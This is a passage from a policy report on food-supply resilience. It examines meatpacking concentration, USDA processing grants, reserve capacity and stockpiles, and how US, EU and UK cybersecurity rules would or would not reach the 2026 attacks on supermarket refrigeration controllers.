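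This is a better test than a simulation of what happened in 2020, but 35 states is a small sample, and the researchers had to estimate how much of each state's slaughter went through each size of plant. They call the study "an illustrative exercise". The result also may not carry over to cyberattacks, because the study is about a disease, and a crowded production line helps a virus spread but makes no difference to ransomware.

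The best academic argument for stricter competition policy does not depend on plant size. *Market Structure and Resilience of Food Supply Chains Under Extreme Events* (Hadachek, Ma and Sexton, 2023) models a crisis in which farm supply falls, shoppers stockpile, and a quarter of processing plants close on average. In the model, when processors had less power over prices, farmers and consumers were better off on average, and their gains varied less from one crisis to the next.

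The same model gives less support for simply adding plants. New processors helped most where there were only three or four to begin with, because they weakened the existing firms' power over prices. Where that power didn't change, new processors made everyone worse off on average, because spreading the same cattle over more plants raises costs. The increase is gradual, with a doubling of plants adding about 3.5% to the cost of processing each animal under the model's assumptions. The model includes crises that affect farms, plants and shoppers together, but not faults in shared equipment that could close more than one plant.

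Save US Farms' *USDA Beef Grants Won't Fix the Consolidation Crisis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the campaigners' side, arguing that money for new plants does not reduce the big packers' market power. People can therefore favour breaking up the industry and still doubt that subsidising small plants is the way to do it.

### Have grants for small plants worked?

The US government has nevertheless relied heavily on subsidies. Its Meat and Poultry Processing Expansion Program began in 2022 and excludes companies that dominate the national market. In the first round, a grant could cover at most a fifth of a project's cost, up to $25 million. *New Meat, Poultry Processing Grants* (Clayton, 2024) reported in September 2024 that USDA had awarded the last of the money.

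By then it had made 74 awards worth more than $325 million. USDA lists among the results capacity for 800,000 more cattle and 23 million more chickens a year and over 1,200 new jobs, according to Pork Business' *Final Grants Through the Meat and Poultry Processing Expansion Program Announced*. Many of the projects were still in development, so it is unclear how much of this capacity was in use.

Even if the figure of 800,000 cattle is accurate, it is less than 3% of the number that packers slaughtered in 2025. It is about 3,100 per working day, while the three plants that Tyson and JBS permanently closed in 2025 and 2026 could together handle about 10,000 a day. The grants have not made up for those closures, although they may have significantly helped ranchers near the new plants.

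Oversight of the grants was poor. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Meat and Poultry Processing Expansion Program* (2025) found that 14 of the 20 recipients due a yearly site visit had not had one. In all three grants that the inspectors examined closely, officials had paid some early expenses without the required approval. The inspectors questioned all $208 million of the first round because the controls were so weak, though this doesn't mean that recipients misspent the money. The agency running the programme disputed the figure.

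At least one supported business failed, leaving farmers who depended on its new plant without a ready alternative. Pure Prairie Poultry received a $7 million grant and a $39 million guaranteed loan, then closed its Iowa plant in 2024, blaming the after-effects of the pandemic and low chicken prices, according to Fortune (2024). Up to 50 farmers were left with more than 2 million chickens and no feed or nowhere to send them, according to the Office of Rep. Finstad (2024).

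The programme has since restarted. *USDA announces expansion grants for meat processors* (Fortozo, 2026) reports 147 awards in 40 states worth $57 million, or about $390,000 each. Grants of that size pay for equipment and renovations more than for new slaughterhouses. Separately, USDA is guaranteeing a $24.6 million loan for a Texas plant that will handle about 400 cattle a day, or roughly 100,000 a year, just enough to count as a medium plant in the study of 35 states.

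These plants are entering a market where capacity still exceeds the supply of cattle, even after the recent closures, according to an assessment quoted in High Plains Journal. Azzam (2025), in *Beef Packing Resilience and Plant Size during COVID-19*, writes that big packers have long-standing contracts with the main feedlots. He thinks medium plants have the best chance in regions with smaller, scattered feedlots or in speciality markets.

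Nobody yet knows how much of the new capacity would have existed without the grants. A project supported by NIFA (2026), USDA's research-funding agency, will compare hiring, activity and capacity at plants that received grants with those at similar plants that did not. This should show whether the grants made businesses grow. Whether they made the meat supply safer is harder to measure, and depends partly on what the plants buy. If most of them spend the money on the same make of connected equipment, the programme will have added a shared dependency along with the new plants.

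### Paying for spare capacity

Ma and Lusk's most useful result for policy may come from a side test. In the main model, plants that stay open cannot increase production. When the researchers allowed them to, the average loss at a 30% risk of closure fell from 29.8% to 16.6%, and the chance of losing more than a fifth of output dropped to zero. Changing the number or size of plants had not reduced the average loss.

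That test is generous, because the open plants had to produce about 19% more than normal. Plants running at 83% of capacity could just manage that. If they were running at 95%, they could add only 5%, and the industry would still lose more than a quarter of its output.

Before the pandemic, packers had been using up this slack. The share of weekly steer and heifer slaughter that took place on Saturdays rose from 2.1% in 2015 to 9.2% in 2019, according to a presentation on AgManager.info. The presentation also distinguishes physical capacity, which is what the building and machinery can handle, from operational capacity, which is what a plant can get done with the staff and systems it has. The Kansas fire destroyed physical capacity, while COVID-19 mostly reduced operational capacity. A cyberattack usually reduces operational capacity too, so the machinery can run again once the company's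 computers are restored.

Holding slaughter capacity in reserve would not be very expensive per animal. Packers slaughter about 113,000 cattle per working day, so a 5% reserve would be about 5,600 a day. If a plant that handles 1,500 cattle a day costs $300 million, building that reserve would cost around $1.1 billion. Financing this at 8% a year would cost $90 million annually, or about $3 for each animal slaughtered, plus maintenance.

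Staffing is the bigger problem, because an idle plant has no trained crew ready to run it. It would make more sense to pay existing plants to run below full capacity and keep enough workers to add shifts. The government would then have to check that packers kept that capacity in reserve, even in good years. A reserve line is no use against a cyberattack if it runs on the same network or controllers as the line it is supposed to replace.

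### What a national stockpile can cover

Stocks help because they already exist when an outage begins. In Switzerland, which has one of the best-known national schemes, companies that import or produce staples must by law keep reserves of sugar, rice, cooking oil, wheat and animal feed, in most cases enough for two to four months. The companies own the stocks and sell the oldest goods as they replace them, and import levies help pay for storage. According to official estimates from the late 2010s, the whole scheme, which also covers fuel and medicines, cost very roughly 10 to 15 francs per resident a year.

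These reserves are a cheap way to cover an outage of a few weeks, because they last longer than almost any cyberattack on a food company so far. They help whether the cause is ransomware, a fire or a closed river, so nobody has to predict what will cause the next crisis.

But a reserve can replace only the foods it contains, and only if they have already passed the stage of production that failed. Wheat in a silo is little help if the mills have stopped, so a country worried about its mills needs to store flour, which doesn't keep as long. Frozen meat keeps for months but needs refrigeration, and if the cold stores use the same controllers as the plants they back up, the same attack could spoil the reserve. Companies also need a record of what is stored where that they can read without their usual computers, as the Dutch cheese shortage showed.

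Gomez and colleagues suggest that governments could use estimates like theirs to decide how large reserves should be and where to keep them, and that shops in higher-risk areas could hold slightly more stock. To cover cyberattacks, such estimates would also need data on which suppliers share equipment.

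## What do governments require of food companies?

The European Union has a general cybersecurity law in force that covers food companies, though it leaves out most shops. The United States and the United Kingdom have no such law in force. The United States passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022 but has not finished the rule that would put it into effect. The UK's new cybersecurity bill is still before Parliament and does not cover food. The table shows the position as of 5 December 2026.

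| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Incident-reporting act of 2022 (CIRCIA) | NIS2 directive | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
| Status | Final rule awaiting White House approval | In force, through each country's own law | Not yet law |
| Food firms covered | Larger companies, as proposed | Medium and large manufacturers and wholesalers | None |
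| Security required | None | Measures in proportion to the risk | None for food |
| Deadline for reporting an attack | 72 hours (24 for a ransom payment) | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then one month | None for food |
| Enforcer | CISA | National authorities | None for food |

### American agencies and their powers

The US Department of Agriculture inspects slaughterhouses, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees most other food factories. The two agencies jointly lead the government's work to protect the food sector, while the cybersecurity agency CISA advises and coordinates across all sectors. None of them sets general cybersecurity standards for food companies.

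Two FDA requirements come close to making food companies prepare for a cyberattack that stops production. One makes larger factories plan against deliberate contamination meant to harm large numbers of people, but it doesn't cover lost production. The other, introduced after the 2022 infant-formula shortage, requires makers of formula and medical foods to notify the FDA of serious interruptions in production and keep plans for dealing with them. It applies whatever the cause, including a cyberattack, but covers only a tiny part of the food supply.

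### The American reporting law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA, applies to 16 sectors, including food and agriculture. Once its rule takes effect, a covered company will have to report a serious attack to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

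CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still there on 10 November, and CISA does not appear to have published it since. The White House review can take up to 90 days (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*), which would mean a decision by about 30 December.

The government has not published the final text, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so the best guide is CISA's 2024 proposal. It covers any company in the 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet a sector-specific test. Fein and his co-authors, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, explain that an attack on any of a covered company's systems could be reportable if it significantly disrupted operations.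 The attacks on JBS and UNFI would almost certainly have qualified, even though they mainly affected office computers.

CISA held public meetings on the proposal in June 2026, with food and agriculture scheduled for 16 June (Federal Register, 2026). Many speakers wanted to drop the size test. The proposal has no food-specific test, so without the size test even a very large meatpacker could fall outside the law unless CISA added a test for food companies.

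A company that fails to report can face a demand for information, then a subpoena and a court case. But CIRCIA requires only reports, so a cold store that left its controllers open to the internet for years would comply as long as it reported any break-in on time.

### Bills and voluntary sharing

Congress has several bills on farm and food cybersecurity, which mostly place requirements on government. The Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act would require the agriculture secretary to assess cyber risks every two years and run an annual crisis exercise for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act of 2025*. The Senate version went to the agriculture committee in February 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act of 2025*. An earlier version failed to pass in the previous Congress. The U.S. Congress' *Precision Agriculture Cybersecurity Act* (2026),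 introduced in June, would have two departments report on connected farm equipment. Ashford describes another proposal, which would set up a university research centre.

None of these bills appears to have become law, and any that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends. The exercises could still be useful because they might show, before an attack, which companies depend on the same supplier.

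Companies can also warn each other through the Food and Ag-ISAC, but it cannot require them to join, report attacks or fix weaknesses. A 2015 law encourages such sharing by protecting companies from some of the legal risk. A company that fears being sued over a warning may wait for legal advice before sharing it, and a warning that arrives a week late is of little use to a competitor with the same equipment. The law lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress extended it only until 30 January 2026 (JD Supra, *On the Sixth Day of Data*). In November 2026, infrastructure associations asked for a ten-year renewal, citing threats from AI (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

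### NIS2 and the size threshold

The EU's NIS2 directive covers food businesses engaged in wholesale distribution or in industrial production and processing. A company generally has to comply if it has at least 50 staff, or if its annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. The food category does not include retail, so it covers a supermarket company only if that company is also a wholesaler or manufacturer.

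Covered companies must assess their risks, keep backups, plan for recovery and consider the security of their suppliers. They must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

National authorities enforce these duties. The directive places food among the sectors it supervises less strictly, so inspectors normally inspect companies only after signs of a problem. Each country must set its maximum fine at no less than €7 million or 1.4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and several, including France, missed the deadline.

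The threshold spares small businesses the paperwork, but it uses a company's size to estimate how much harm its failure would do. That works for a slaughterhouse, but it works badly for small businesses that use the same equipment. 500 butchers with the same refrigeration controller could together lose more food than one medium-sized factory, and none would reach the threshold.

### Duties on equipment makers

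The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of connected products, from household gadgets to industrial controllers. Its first requirements took effect on 11 September 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*), a month before the French refrigeration attack. Manufacturers must now report severe security incidents affecting their products and any flaw that attackers are exploiting.

The reporting duty covers old products that are still in use, but manufacturers do not have to fix them. *EU cyber law won't force fixes for fridge controllers* (Martin, 2026) quotes ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as saying that manufacturers need not repair flaws in products sold before 11 December 2027 or in products whose support period has ended. Both exemptions apply to the controllers attacked in France. Danfoss had withdrawn some of its affected products in 2016 and declared others obsolete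 in 2021. ENISA would not say whether any manufacturer had reported the attacks.

From December 2027, manufacturers will have to state how long they will support each new product, and that period should reflect how long the product is likely to last. The benefits will come slowly. A refrigeration controller that runs for 15 years and is sold just before the deadline could still be in use in late 2042, and its owner would have no legal right to updates.

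The act may also have given manufacturers a reason to stop supporting old equipment sooner. In an October 2025 newsletter that Martin describes, Danfoss announced a strict end to service for several older products, explaining that continued support would bring "new legal obligations to maintain security updates". Danfoss might have ended support anyway, because it had last sold the products years earlier. But an owner who needs a working controller to last another five years is worse off without the manufacturer's support.

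The same newsletter also mentioned earlier attacks on shops in Russia and Israel that used Danfoss controllers. This information was therefore available in a manufacturer's newsletter a year before the French attack.

EU liability law won't help the French shops either. A revised Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026, but only to new products, not those already sold. Under the directive, a product can be considered defective if its maker fails to provide security updates within its control. But the directive compensates people for injury and damage to private property, not businesses for lost stock. A supermarket whose frozen food spoiled would still have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on its insurance.

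### Why Britain's bill leaves out food

Britain's existing cybersecurity regulations cover services such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. According to Westminster Brief, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add data centres, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and medium and large managed service providers, which run other organisations' computers remotely. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November and that the Lords were due to take the bill up again on 7 December.

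There was some confusion within the government about whether the bill covered food. In September 2025 a minister told the Lords that it would cover "I am told, food security", then wrote to correct the record (UK Parliament's *Jaguar Land Rover Cyberattack UQ*). In February 2026 a committee of MPs debated a clause that would have had the environment secretary regulate the food supply chain (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 24* (2026)). Another proposed clause dealt with food distributed through large chains (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill 2024-26*). Neither appears to have made it into the bill.

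The minister Kanishka Narayan defended leaving food out of the bill by saying that the bill was for services whose loss would pose an imminent threat. In TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*, he pointed to the food market's "diversity, competitive nature and alternative provision". One MP objected that the government had treated food as essential during the pandemic, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*.

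Later events partly supported both sides. Narayan was right that shoppers could usually go elsewhere, since neither wave of refrigeration attacks caused a general shortage. But his argument depends on competitors failing separately, and in France at least six competing groups lost refrigeration on the same night. Britain's food market is also less varied than he implied, because nine retailers sell almost all of the food.

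Ministers have used persuasion instead. After attacks on Marks & Spencer and Harrods, the food security minister wrote to the heads of major food retailers with advice, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. Marks & Spencer, which had more reason than most companies to act after an expensive attack, later signed a voluntary pledge to improve its security (Scroxton, 2026, *M&S among first businesses to sign UK government’s resilience pledge*).

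Pressure for a wider law has grown since the refrigeration attacks. On 16 November a Lords committee called the bill's scope "limited" and urged ministers to extend it (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). In *The cold chain is critical infrastructure*, Ashby (2026) writes on behalf of Britain's frozen-food companies that the country should start treating refrigerated supply as critical. Industries rarely ask for a status that can bring regulation, though it can also bring government help.

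### Would the rules have reached the refrigeration attacks?

Most of the shops and equipment makers involved in the 2026 attacks would have had no duty under these laws to secure the refrigeration.

| Those involved | Most relevant law | Duty to secure the refrigeration? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent supermarkets and butchers in the EU | NIS2 | Probably not, because they are retailers |
| EU supermarket groups that also run wholesale businesses | NIS2 | Possibly, if the same company owns the shops |
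| EU wholesalers, slaughterhouses and food factories | NIS2 | Yes, if large enough and national law is in place |
| British meat suppliers | UK bill | No |
| Makers of the obsolete controllers | Cyber Resilience Act | No, but they must report attacks |
| Shops on American military bases | CIRCIA | No |

The American shops belong to the Defense Department, which has its own rules. The department is not a civilian agency, so even the existing duty to report to CISA does not apply to the shops.

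Being covered by NIS2 would not guarantee that a company is protected. The wholesaler Metro, the kind of business the directive was written for, was among the French victims, though this is a poor test because France was late in applying the directive. A company can also write a sound security policy for its computers and forget a controller that a contractor installed ten years ago.

Britain's bill might cover some refrigeration indirectly. A contractor that monitors refrigeration for hundreds of supermarkets would have to meet the new standards if it counts as a managed service provider, although the supermarkets would not. After an attack, it would also have to tell the customers likely to be affected. It is unclear whether a refrigeration company would count, since the category was designed for IT support. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend,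 2026) describes a late amendment that would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers, but it is aimed more at untrustworthy companies than at obsolete products.

Food-hygiene law already covers the businesses that cybersecurity law leaves out. Even the smallest butcher must keep chilled food cold, and inspectors visit to check. If the law also required a temperature alarm that works independently of the main controller, inspectors could easily check for it on the same visits without needing to understand computer networks.

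### The case for mandatory rules and the objections

The main argument for requiring companies to protect themselves is that a company does not bear the full cost of its own failure. In an invented example, a shop has a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost it €50,000, and protection costs €800 a year. The shop's expected loss is only €500 a year, so a sensible owner would not buy the protection. If the same attack would also cost neighbours and customers €40,000, the total expected loss is €900 and the protection is worth buying. The gap between private and public losses widens when many shops fail together.

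Reporting requirements have a similar justification, because an agency that hears from fifty shops with warm freezers can recognize an attack that each shop might mistake for a maintenance problem. Mascellino quotes Chris Butera of CISA as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". But reports arrive after the damage, and the French attack was over in a night. Reports would have helped most if they had described smaller attacks beforehand.

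Companies complain about cost mostly because requirements are duplicated. A panel convened by GAO, the US audit office, heard that one incident at an energy or water company can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions (Ampyx Cyber, *CIRCIA Harmonization*). Sean Cairncross, the White House's cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to existing ones (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) points out that companies selling in both Britain and the EU also face overlapping rules. The objection is weaker for food than for energy, because most food companies have few cybersecurity duties to duplicate.

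The objection that small firms cannot comply is stronger. A butcher who is throwing away stock cannot also write an incident report within 72 hours, and may not know that an attack was the cause. Daigle and Odd accept that most Canadian farms lack the resources to manage these risks, and propose setting expectations for the farms' technology vendors and service providers instead. This would put the duty on the few companies able to meet it. However, the Danfoss newsletter shows that a vendor may meet a new duty by dropping old customers. A law could limit this by requiring vendors to give notice, or to help owners disconnect equipment they no longer support.

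It is harder to prevent companies from complying only on paper. Some participants in CISA's meetings warned that vague reporting rules would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports, and others worried about gathering details of many companies' unrepaired weaknesses in one place. Rules that require results are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. For example, an inspector can switch off a cold store's main controller for ten minutes and check whether the alarm rings, and will learn more from that than from a signed policy.

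No published study appears to compare attacks on similar food companies with and without cybersecurity rules. Researchers could eventually compare the EU, where factories will operate under NIS2, with Britain, where similar factories will have no such law. They would have to compare stoppages or spoiled food. If they counted reported incidents, the EU would look worse simply because its companies have to report them.

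Voluntary action can also be faster. Britain took thousands of refrigeration controllers offline in about three weeks without a new law, while CIRCIA's rule is still unfinished more than four years after the act passed. But a voluntary effort can start only after someone notices the flaw, and it works only if companies respond. Governments could reasonably impose binding duties on large food companies, equipment makers and remote-service firms, with simple physical checks and free help for small shops.

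### Outages in merger review

Governments can also reduce the risk when two large food companies want to merge, but they seldom do. Competition authorities mainly ask whether a merger would raise the prices shoppers pay or lower the prices farmers receive. They may order the companies to sell some plants, but they do not usually ask whether the merged company will put all its remaining plants on one computer network, or how much food would be lost if that network failed.

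Canada and Britain are partial exceptions. Canada's transport department reviewed how the Bunge–Viterra merger would affect supply chains, alongside the usual competition review. British ministers can intervene in mergers on a short list of public-interest grounds, and in 2020 they added the country's ability to deal with public health emergencies to that list. A ground for food supply during an outage would follow the same logic.

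An authority could approve a merger on condition that the two companies keep their plant control systems separate, with backups that do not depend on each other. That would cost less than blocking the deal, but it would remove some of the savings that motivated it, and someone would have to check compliance for years. A merger can also improve security if a buyer with good security takes over a company that had no security staff.

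Merger review would not have prevented the refrigeration attacks, because the victims had not merged. The shops had separately bought similar equipment, and no authority reviews such purchases.
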